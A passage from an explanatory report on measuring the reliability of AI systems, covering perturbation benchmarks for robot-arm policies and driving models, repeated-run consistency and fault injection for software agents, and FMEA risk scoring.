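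Proofs are more useful for the small conventional parts of a system. The delivery robot's makers could add a separate circuit that applies the brakes whenever its radar detects something moving towards the kerb, whatever the vision software outputs. They could check that circuit's logic exhaustively and use the result as evidence for their prior. If that evidence justified 90% confidence in the engineering goal instead of 10%, the trial would need 8,300 crossings instead of 57,100. Salako and Muhammad still treated verification this way in 2026, as one kind of evidence that informs an assessor's starting confidence but doesn't determine it. To choose that starting confidence well, an assessor would want to know how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting those figures.

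## Experiments on robots and vehicles under changed conditions

Testers keep the task fixed, change one condition by a measured amount, such as turning a camera by ten degrees, and compare the success rate with the rate under the original conditions. The smaller the drop, the more robust the system is to that change. These experiments can test some changes that are too large for a robustness proof, which covers very small changes to an image, and some conditions that may not occur during a road trial.

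The design comes from image recognition. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a set of standard test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other damage, each at five strengths. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, credit ImageNet-C and similar tests with making this a standard way to measure robustness. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies the design to recordings from car cameras, with 12 kinds of damage at five strengths.

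A robot's movement determines what its camera sees next, so a slightly wrong movement can lead to an unfamiliar view and then to a worse movement. Experiments on robots therefore usually count completed tasks rather than correct labels for individual photographs.

### Robot arms in simulation

Most of the recent robot-arm experiments test vision-language-action policies. A policy is the program that controls a robot's movements. This kind takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and often readings of the arm's position. From these it produces movement commands. Developers often take a policy already trained on a large body of data and adapt it to a new job with demonstrations filmed by one fixed camera (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*).

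The usual test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The best open policies complete well over 90% of them, which makes the policies hard to tell apart. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on these tasks under seven kinds of change. Performance fell unevenly, as the results for two of the policies show.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT: tasks completed | UniVLA: tasks completed |
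|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Position or angle of the outside camera | 59.7% | 4.3% |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 80.0% |
| Noise and blur in the image | 76.7% | 25.3% |
| Placing of objects, or extra objects | 77.1% | 34.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT's fairly good score with reworded instructions is misleading. Its success on one group of tasks hardly changed when Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to carry out the original task. Changing an input has no effect on a policy that does not use it, so testers should check that a system uses an input before calling it robust to changes in that input.

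*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released systems on simulated LIBERO tasks under the same kinds of change. ("Industrial" refers to who released the systems.) On unchanged tasks, the systems' success rates ranged from 96.5% to 98.1%. Under the six kinds of change that do not involve language, their averages ranged from 70.7% to 85.3%. Changes to the camera and to the robot did the most harm, cutting average success to 58% and 60% respectively, while changes in lighting left it at 95%.

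The system with the highest score on unchanged tasks came fifth of six under changed conditions, and the one with the lowest score came first. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.37, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With only six systems this could easily be chance, and the scores on unchanged tasks were so close that their order was partly chance too, so the results don't show that better systems are more fragile. But a buyer who chose by the scores on unchanged tasks would have learned almost nothing about robustness.

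*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 changes at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% on unchanged tasks to an average of 40–63% across the changes. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, reducing success to about a third of the normal rate. Delaying commands reduced it to 48% of the normal rate, and dropping some commands reduced it to 70%.

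The policies failed in very different ways, which these averages don't show. As motion blur increased across three strengths, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60%, then 29%, then 2% of its normal success, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68%. A test at only the mildest strength would have made the two look similar. Adding a distracting instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero even at the mildest strength, while most of the other policies kept more than 60% of their normal success.

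In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the hardware set-up. Their eleven changes included cameras knocked out of position, poor calibration between camera and arm, commands that ran too strongly or too slowly, and worn gripper pads. They also checked that either a controller given information about the fault or at least one of the policies could still solve the tasks in every condition. Without this check, a low score might only show that the testers had made the task impossible.

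The average success rate across eight policies was 93.2% with the normal set-up and fell to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% over five increasing levels of change. Cui and colleagues considered only the first level's effect small enough to treat as harmless. That level included twisting a camera by 2 degrees or moving the robot's base by 1 cm. Results like these could help an operator decide how firmly to fix a camera and how often to check it.

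Two of these tests gave conflicting results on noise in the arm's reported hand position. Chen and colleagues found it among the most damaging changes, leaving policies with 39% of their normal success, while Cui and colleagues found that it made no difference. Both tests included OpenVLA-OFT. A further experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests one possible reason for the conflict. Noise in the position reported to OpenVLA-OFT did no harm, but 2 cm of the same noise in the controller's own estimate of the arm's position cut the model's success from 96% to 47%. To make tests comparable, testers therefore need to state how large a change was and where in the system they introduced it, as well as naming it.

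### Several changes at once

Real conditions often change together. The invented delivery robot judges 99% of crossings correctly on dry days, 95% in rain and 80% on wet nights. Suppose it also manages 96% on dry nights. If rain and darkness each removed their usual share of its accuracy, the figure for wet nights would be

99% × (95/99) × (96/99) = 92%.

The true figure is 80%, because headlights glare off the road only when it is both dark and wet. A maker who tested only in daytime rain and on dry nights would miss most of the problem.

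Fei and colleagues compared pairs of changes in this way, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each. The model consistently succeeded less often than the results for each change alone would suggest.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, followed individual cases as well as averages. Their test, LIBERO-CTRL, changes six things: camera position, lighting, the arm's starting position, image quality, how accurately the arm carries out commands, and the wording of the instruction. They used ten starting states for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks, which gave 400 cases. They ran six policies on every case, once with each change alone and once with all six together, keeping each change the same size in both. They repeated this at three strengths.

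This design produces three success rates, which their six-case example illustrates. Three of the changes each cause a different case to fail, and the other three cause no failures.

- Multiplying the six separate success rates gives (5/6)³ × 1³ = 57.9%. This is the share of cases that should survive every change separately if the failures are independent.
- Three of the six cases do survive every change separately, which is 50%.
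- With all six changes together, the policy completes two cases, or 33.3%.

The gap between 57.9% and 50% depends on which cases fail under each change. If all three harmful changes had made the same case fail, five of the six cases (83.3%) would have survived every change separately. Testers can measure this gap without combining any changes, as long as they use the same cases each time. They need the combined run to measure the fall from 50% to 33.3%.

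Even then, the fall from three successes to two does not show how many of the six outcomes changed. Only one might have changed, if a case that had succeeded under a single change now failed. Three would have changed if there were two new failures and one new success, and five if there were three new failures and two new successes.

Sawada and Kasahara call a case an emergent failure if the policy completes it under each change alone but fails it under all six together. A compensated success is a case that fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six. As shares of all cases,

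change in success rate = compensated successes − emergent failures,

outcomes changed = compensated successes + emergent failures.

For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle strength, emergent failures made up 13.5% of the 400 cases and compensated successes 13.75%. The success rate therefore changed by only 0.25 percentage points, although 27.25% of outcomes changed. The policy VLA-JEPA had the largest share of changed outcomes, 34.5%, at the same strength. At the mildest strength, three-quarters of VLA-JEPA's failures in the combined run were on cases it had completed under every change separately, so testing one change at a time would have missed them.

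Luck could account for some of the changed outcomes. A policy that failed 5% of runs at random, whatever the conditions, would complete all six separate runs in 74% of cases (0.95⁶). In the combined run, it would fail 5% of those cases and complete 95% of the others, so about 29% of outcomes would change even if the conditions did not interact. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three policies that choose their movements partly at random, including VLA-JEPA, and found similar rates, but random failures would also produce similar rates each time. It would be more informative to run the same case twice under the same conditions and count how often the outcome changed.

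Luck cannot easily explain all of the changed outcomes. Nearly all of the imaginary policy's changed outcomes are compensated successes, but VLA-JEPA's 34.5% was made up of 22.75% emergent failures and 11.75% compensated successes. OpenVLA-OFT is also not one of the policies that choose partly at random.

Multiplying the six success rates also makes the prediction too low, because it counts a policy's ordinary failures six times. OpenVLA-OFT completes 96.7% of unchanged tasks in this test, so even six harmless changes would give a predicted rate of 0.967⁶, or 82%. This may partly explain why OpenVLA-OFT did better than the product in the combined test at the middle strength, while the pairs that Fei and colleagues tested did worse than predicted. Their method excludes ordinary failures, as does the delivery robot's sum.

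The combined run also does not show which of the six changes interact. Testing every pair would take 15 more runs per case, and testing every combination of two to five changes would take 56.

### A physical arm with a moved camera

Huang and colleagues tested whether camera changes matter outside simulation. They taught a physical arm to put a battery in a box, close a laptop lid and take headphones off a stand, filming the demonstrations with three cameras at once. They then tested the policy with a single camera, sometimes in one of the three original positions and sometimes in a new one. They blacked out the wrist camera throughout so that the policy could not rely on an unchanged view.

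With ordinary training on all three views, the arm succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts from the familiar positions and 48 of 90 from the new ones. Huang and colleagues then trained another version of the policy, penalising it when it chose different movements for images of the same moment from different cameras. It succeeded in 79 of 90 attempts from the familiar positions and 67 of 90 from the new ones.

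The improvement from 53% to 74% is probably real, but 90 attempts are too few to estimate its size precisely. If the attempts were independent, a 95% interval for the gain would be about 7 to 35 percentage points. The headphones were still difficult, with 16 failures in 30 attempts from new positions. These failures often occurred because the camera could not see the thin band clearly as the gripper closed, and training cannot recover detail that is missing from the image.

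### Driving in bad weather and with damaged images

Weather affects each kind of sensor differently. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce contrast and add noise in camera images. Fog and precipitation also scatter the laser pulses that lidar uses to measure distance, so it detects fewer points. Radar is less affected but gives only a coarse picture. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) argues that researchers have not yet adequately measured how current object detectors perform in bad weather.

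Many driving tests use recorded images, so their results may not predict what a car will do on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied 72 changes to recorded camera and lidar data, then repeated those the computer could apply in real time in a moving Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and three bends. One of the two driving systems tested steered directly from camera images, and the other used lidar to detect obstacles and plan a path.

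For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure rate on the road was 0.56. None of the five worst combinations of change and strength on recordings was among the five worst on the road. On recordings, artificial raindrops caused more than three times as much average error as a blur like frosted glass. On the road, the car completed the route with raindrops at full strength, but the blur made it oversteer and fail.

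The lidar results were even harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.40 between lost detections and failures. The system sometimes lost parked cars for a few frames, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think even these short gaps may have caused collisions. A detector that finds a parked car in 95% of frames may be dangerous if its misses occur together as the vehicle approaches, though it may be safe if they are scattered.

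The road test left out simulated fog and rain in the camera images because the computer could not produce them within the 33 milliseconds available for each image. The car drove on only one street. The experiment is good evidence that results from recordings can mislead, but it does not show how safe either system would be in fog.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, added artificial fog to 1,996 recorded scenes. They tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans the next 6.4 seconds of a car's path and writes a reason for it. Its planned path was on average 2.00 m from the correct one with clean images, 2.09 m in dense fog and 2.06 m in darkness. Very strong image noise raised the average distance to 2.30 m.

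Individual plans changed much more than these averages suggest. Changes for better and worse can cancel in an average, as in LIBERO-CTRL. In dense fog, 47% of paths differed from the clean-image path by more than 5 m on Priyadershi and Frtunikj's measure. They describe deviations above 5 m as large enough to carry a car across several lanes, but their formula combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path, so a steady gap of just over 60 cm would reach the threshold.

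The model's written reasons were a better guide to problems. When added noise, fog or a change in brightness altered the stated reason, the path changed about five times as much as when the reason stayed the same. In one case the model stopped mentioning the vehicle ahead and wrote that nothing needed its attention. The model's stated confidence was the same with damaged images as with clean ones. An operator cannot yet use a changed reason as a warning on the road, because the method compares it with the model's reason for a clean image of the same scene, which a car in fog does not have. Alpamayo R1 also needed 8 to 15 seconds per scene in these tests, which is far too slow for driving.

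### Whether the changes are too artificial

One objection to the robot-arm tests is that they measure a weakness of the benchmark. Developers trained these policies on LIBERO demonstrations with a fixed camera and familiar object positions, so a policy could score well by memorising the scene. The changes are also computer-generated, and nobody has shown that "level 3" corresponds to any real change in a factory or kitchen.

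Much of this is right, and Fei and colleagues suspected memorisation when success fell after they moved the target objects. But developers often adapt policies for real use in the same way, from demonstrations with one fixed camera, and people sometimes knock cameras. The weakness also appears outside simulated tabletops, since the physical arm lost accuracy when its camera moved and the Passat left its path when its images were damaged.

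The objection applies more strongly to the exact percentages. Chen and colleagues gave equal weight to each of their 22 changes, ten of which concern vision. A warehouse with steady lighting and unreliable radio links would need different weights, taken from its own operational profile. Without such a profile, the tests are more useful for finding weak points and setting limits on use than for predicting a failure rate.

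Test sites that produce artificial rain or fog offer a compromise. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes closed tracks and halls where engineers can repeat the same conditions around a real sensor. One of them, CARISSMA, can produce about 104 mm of rain an hour. Real drops reach the lens, an effect that a filter applied to a recorded image can only imitate.

### What training on varied conditions repairs

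Developers can use the same artificial changes to train a system. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different position. The average over all seven kinds of change rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The training and test conditions came from the same set of changes, so the camera result does not show that the system could handle a kind of change it had not been trained on.

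Cui and colleagues later tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT with this training on their hardware faults. It did better when the outside camera moved, but no better when the calibration between camera and arm was wrong, a fault that leaves the images unchanged. X-VLA, a policy with a different design, handled that fault better. It specifies where the arm should go instead of how far to move from its present position, so it can keep correcting an error. It completed 96.8% of tasks with the faulty calibration, against 97.6% normally. But it was one of the worst policies when the outside camera moved, completing about 30% of tasks.

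The driving experiment gives the best evidence that training on artificially damaged images can help in real conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the camera system on such images and drove it in four conditions: a wet road, sun glare, mud on the windscreen and raindrops on the windscreen. The retrained system completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. The artificial changes did not have to look much like the real ones. But the training and test runs used the same street, with only three runs per condition, so the result may not hold on another road.

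Varied training can also make a system worse in ordinary conditions. In simulation, Huang and colleagues found that mixing in images from other camera positions raised success with a moved camera from 16.8% to 74.7%, but lowered success with the normal camera from 91.1% to 78.7%. Their method of pairing images of the same moment avoided this loss and reached 87.2% with a moved camera. When they restricted the range of camera positions in training, the method still helped with most kinds of new position, but it did worse than ordinary training on the same images when the camera was raised to 15 degrees after training at 8 degrees.

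## Experiments on software agents: repeated runs and injected faults

A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It might search the web, edit a file, change a booking or pay a refund. The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next with the same instructions and tools. Testers therefore run each task several times under the same conditions, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a reworded instruction or a broken tool had made a difference.

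### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose the shop that owns the delivery robot also uses an agent to handle refund requests, and the agent gets 90% of them right (an invented figure). If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the probability that the agent succeeds on all k attempts, written pass^k, is 0.9^k, or 43% for eight attempts. The probability that it succeeds at least once, written pass@k, is 1 − 0.1^k, which is almost exactly 1 for eight attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep one that passes the tests, but the shop needs pass^k because it pays each refund before anyone checks it.

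Agents with the same 90% average can fail in very different ways. One might have a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request. Another might always fail on gift-card orders, which make up a tenth of requests, and handle all the others correctly. The second agent would succeed eight times out of eight on 90% of requests, and the shop could send gift-card orders to a person.

Current models fall between these extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times on a set of auditing tasks. The last column of the table shows how often all eight runs would have succeeded if every task had been equally hard for the model.

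| Model | Success on a single run | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight | Eight in eight if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% | 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% | under 0.1% |

All five models succeeded eight times in a row far more often than the last column predicts, so their failures cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same average, but Astra solved more tasks at least once and fewer all eight times. A buyer who looked only at single runs would rank Astra well above Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Gemini solved more tasks all eight times.

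Astra is erratic on some kinds of work, but it was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 on the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026). Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, against 9 for Opus, though Opus earned full credit at least once on more tasks (47 against 36). A model's consistency on one kind of work therefore does not reliably predict its consistency on another.

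These figures are also less precise than they look. A system that succeeds in all eight attempts at a task could still have a failure rate as high as 31% on that task, at 95% confidence. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, one model passed 8 of 25 tasks (32%) on all eight runs. If those 25 tasks are a random sample of the work, the true share could be from about 15% to 54%, and running the same tasks more often would hardly narrow that range.

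### What Rabanser and colleagues measure

The most thorough study of these questions is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University. They use "reliability" more broadly than engineers usually do. The engineering definition requires agreement on what counts as failure and an operational profile, and they argue that agents have neither yet. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody knows how often people will ask it to do each kind of task. The researchers therefore measure four aspects of behaviour: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

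Consistency has three parts. The first is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for the task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)².

Three successes in five runs give p = 0.6 and a score of 0.04. Four in five give 0.36. Five in five and none in five both give 1, because an operator can plan around a task that always fails. With only five runs, the score is slightly too high for an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.20, not 0. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with a mixed result, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

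The second part compares the actions an agent takes on different runs. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays, but on the next run checks the policy before looking up the order. One measure compares only how often the agent uses each action, so it gives these runs a perfect score. A second measure counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other (two here), divides by the sequence length (three) and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.33. The third part measures how much the agent's use of resources, such as time and computing, varies between runs.

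Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.90.

For predictability, the agent states after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. The main measure is one minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent is 80% confident, the squared gap is 0.04 if it succeeded and 0.64 if it failed.

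The safety score starts from rules such as "verify the customer's identity" and combines how often the agent breaks them with how much harm the violations could do:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster, and they treat it as a separate requirement. An agent that scores 0.80 on each of the other three and does the worst possible harm in one task out of a hundred would have a safety score of 0.99. Including that score would raise the overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. But the safety score is also an average. An agent that broke a minor rule, with a severity of 0.25, in four tasks out of a hundred would also score 0.99, so a buyer needs to see the severe violations listed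 separately.

### The tests and their results

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 at OpenAI, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash at Google, and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.7 at Anthropic. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Tau-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found no errors.

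Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the testers switched off random word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They had another model, GPT-4o, reword each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They changed the formats of dates, field names and tool responses, and they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. They also blocked several ways agents could reach the GAIA answers, including copies on public websites.

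Accuracy rose steadily over this period, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

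On the study's public leaderboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for tolerating tool faults. Only two reach that level when users reword the instructions, and the lowest score is 0.76. These scores may understate the effect of rewording because they compare averages. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that language models averaged about the same accuracy on reworded questions as on the originals, but were clearly less accurate when they had to answer every version of a question correctly. Rewording improved some answers and worsened others, much as individual cases varied in the combined tests on robot arms.

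Developers have since released stronger models, including the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models in the auditing and programming tests. Those tests measured repeated success on different tasks, so their results cannot extend the Princeton trend. They do show that the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was still large in late 2026.

### Confidence as a warning of failure

An agent that could tell which tasks it was likely to fail would be much easier to use unattended, because it could pass those tasks to a person. This takes both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination means it states higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time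 is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which tasks to check.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent that always reported its average success rate, a, as its confidence would score 1 − a(1 − a) for predictability. In Princeton's published scores, only three of the 15 agents beat the figure for their own success rate, and the other twelve would have scored higher by always reporting that rate, if they had known it.

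Agents can also be underconfident. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran five OpenAI coding agents on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. They succeeded on 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. An operator who relied on that confidence would have a person check a lot of correct work.

### Objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability follows from capability only when an agent is nearly perfect, a level agents have not reached on realistic tasks. A perfect agent is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report full confidence every time. In *New Paper*, an article about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy needed for unattended high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

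The leaderboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because an agent that always reports full confidence gets a predictability score exactly equal to its accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also found a link between consistency and success. Where an agent's pattern of tool calls varied little between runs, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it varied more.

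More capable agents tend to be more reliable by these measures. But two agents with the same accuracy can differ a good deal in reliability, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on the auditing tasks, and that difference matters to a buyer choosing between particular agents.

Reliability may be improving fast enough, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the first version of the study continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues do not expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

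Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the weights in the overall score are a choice, and they invite users to set their own. They fixed the list of measures before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it. Even with equal weights, the ranking depends mostly on predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 across the agents, while robustness ranges only from 0.84 to 0.99. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the tests begin. This suits deployment decisions better, because good calibration cannot make up for unauthorised payments.

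The safety results also depend on GPT-4o, a language model that read the record of each run and graded the violations. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objected that nobody had established how well such a model judges harm. GPT-4o is older than most of the models it graded. If newer agents break rules in ways it tends to miss, some of the reported improvement in safety may not be real. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to have people validate the safety measures.

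They also concede that most agents score close to the maximum for tolerating faults and changed formats, and that their tests cover only some of the disruptions agents meet. The fault scores may be high because agents rarely saw a fault. In the published outline of the test code, the program that injects a fault first retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens 10.5% of the time. If the tests ran as the outline shows, agents saw an error on about 2% of calls, not 20%, and an agent that made ten calls would usually have seen none.

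### Visible and hidden faults

*Claw-Eval* (2026) ran a harsher test, in which calls to simulated services went wrong at rates of up to 60%. Most of these faults were errors, and the rest were delays of a few seconds. As the rate rose, the share of tasks that agents completed in all three of their runs fell sharply. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in the main comparison, completed only 56.5% of tasks all three times at the highest rate. The share completed at least once hardly changed, so testers who counted only each agent's best attempt would have concluded that the faults did almost no harm.

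*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares faults that produce an error message, such as timeouts and server errors, with faults that produce none. In 1,920 trials with six models, Kraishan made a tool time out, removed it, renamed one of its inputs, or let it return a believable but wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low. The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the simulated services produce some errors of their own. Relative to that baseline, a wrong value raised the reporting rate half as much as an explicit error did.

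If the shop's database returned an order's price 40% too high, the refund agent might pay the customer too much without any error appearing. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference in Kraishan's tests. Models that reason at length before acting reported problems less often than their simpler counterparts but changed their plans more often, so their overall recovery rate was no better. The six models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were not the strongest available in 2026, so newer ones may catch more faults.

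Kraishan counted a run with a fault as recovered if it left the files and accounts in the same state as a run by the same model without a fault. But two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly reduced that rate, to 39.9%. A tester who assumed that fault-free runs always end in the same state would have blamed all four faults for variation that also occurs without them.

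### Recovery time and recoverability

Rabanser and colleagues leave out availability and repair time, which they regard as properties of the servers that run an agent. But an agent also spends time working out what to do when a tool fails, and other researchers have begun to measure that time.

Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, estimates that a language model would need about 1.5 seconds to decide how to handle a refund request when a payment service is down. He proposes instead a program that keeps a map of the available tools and the cost of using each. When a payment service fails, the program marks it as unusable and calculates the cheapest remaining route in less than a millisecond. It calls the language model only when no route is left. Across 19 test scenarios, this design led to the correct choice every time with 9 calls to the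 model, while an agent that reasoned about every step needed 123.

The time saved matters less than it seems, because an ordinary tool call can take up to two seconds. The design also reroutes only after a timeout, an error or a refused connection, so the wrong values in Kraishan's tests would not trigger it.

The longest delays usually come when an agent has to wait for a person. *MTTR-A* (2025), which adapts mean time to repair to groups of agents, therefore suggests reporting the median recovery time as well as the mean. Suppose the refund agent recovers from nine failures in two seconds each and waits half an hour for a manager's approval after the tenth. Its median recovery time is two seconds and its mean is about three minutes. The median describes a typical failure, but the shop needs the mean to calculate availability.

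Fast recovery does not help if the damage is already permanent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add recoverability to the four Princeton dimensions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measures it by replaying failed runs, stopping them at successive points and applying the known correct solution from there. The recoverable share ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for telephone-company support tasks, though the coding figure depends heavily on how one defines the repair. Retrying is also risky when an action cannot be undone. If a refund went through just before a timeout, an agent that tries again will pay the customer twice.

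## Listing possible failures before deployment: FMEA and STPA

Testers can inject only the faults they think of. For example, someone had to realize that a database might return a wrong but believable price before anyone could test how an agent responds to it. Makers of safety-critical systems therefore try to list possible failures before release, so they can remove some, test for others, and decide what the system should do when the rest occur. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each of the system's parts or functions could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the harm they want to prevent and ask which commands could cause it, even if every part works.

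### FMEA step by step

The US military published a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and the method later spread to carmaking, hospitals and many other fields. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps. A team with different kinds of expertise chooses a system or process and maps it. For each part or step, the members ask how it could fail, what could cause the failure and what would follow. They then give each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect could be, occurrence is how often the team expects the failure, and detection is how hard the failure would be to notice. The product of the three is called the risk priority number:

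risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

The team then recommends changes, usually starting with the highest numbers. Three rows for the delivery robot might look like this, with invented scores.

| Part or function | Possible failure | Possible effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | The robot does not see a car | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |
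| Reading traffic signals | The robot takes an unlit signal to mean there is no signal | It crosses in front of traffic | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Battery | The battery runs flat on a crossing | The robot blocks a lane until someone collects it | 7 | 4 | 2 | 56 |

The misread signal ranks first, although the team expects it least often, because it could cause a serious crash and the robot would report nothing wrong. The makers could program the robot to treat every unlit signal as red. If that lowered the occurrence score to 1, the product would fall to 63 and the dirty camera would rank first. The severity score would stay at 9 because misreading a signal would be just as dangerous.

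The exercise also makes the team decide what the robot should do after each failure. If dirt covers the lens, the robot can stop at the kerb and ask someone to clean it. If the battery runs flat on a crossing, the robot has no power to reach a fallback state, so its makers have to prevent the failure, for example by not letting the robot start to cross on a low charge.

In FMEA, the team normally considers one failure at a time. They might accept a dirty camera because the radar would still detect the car, and accept a failed radar because the camera would, without considering both problems at once. Engineers study such combinations with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from one unwanted event to the faults that could together cause it.

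### Why the product misleads

The scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. A moderate failure that scores 4, 4 and 4 has a product of 64, while a possibly fatal one that scores 10 for severity and 2 on the other two scales has a product of 40. A team working down from the highest product would deal with the moderate failure first.

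The occurrence score can also understate differences in probability. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) used a five-point scale on which 1 meant a probability of 0.01% and 5 meant 50%. A failure 5,000 times as likely as another therefore got only five times the score.

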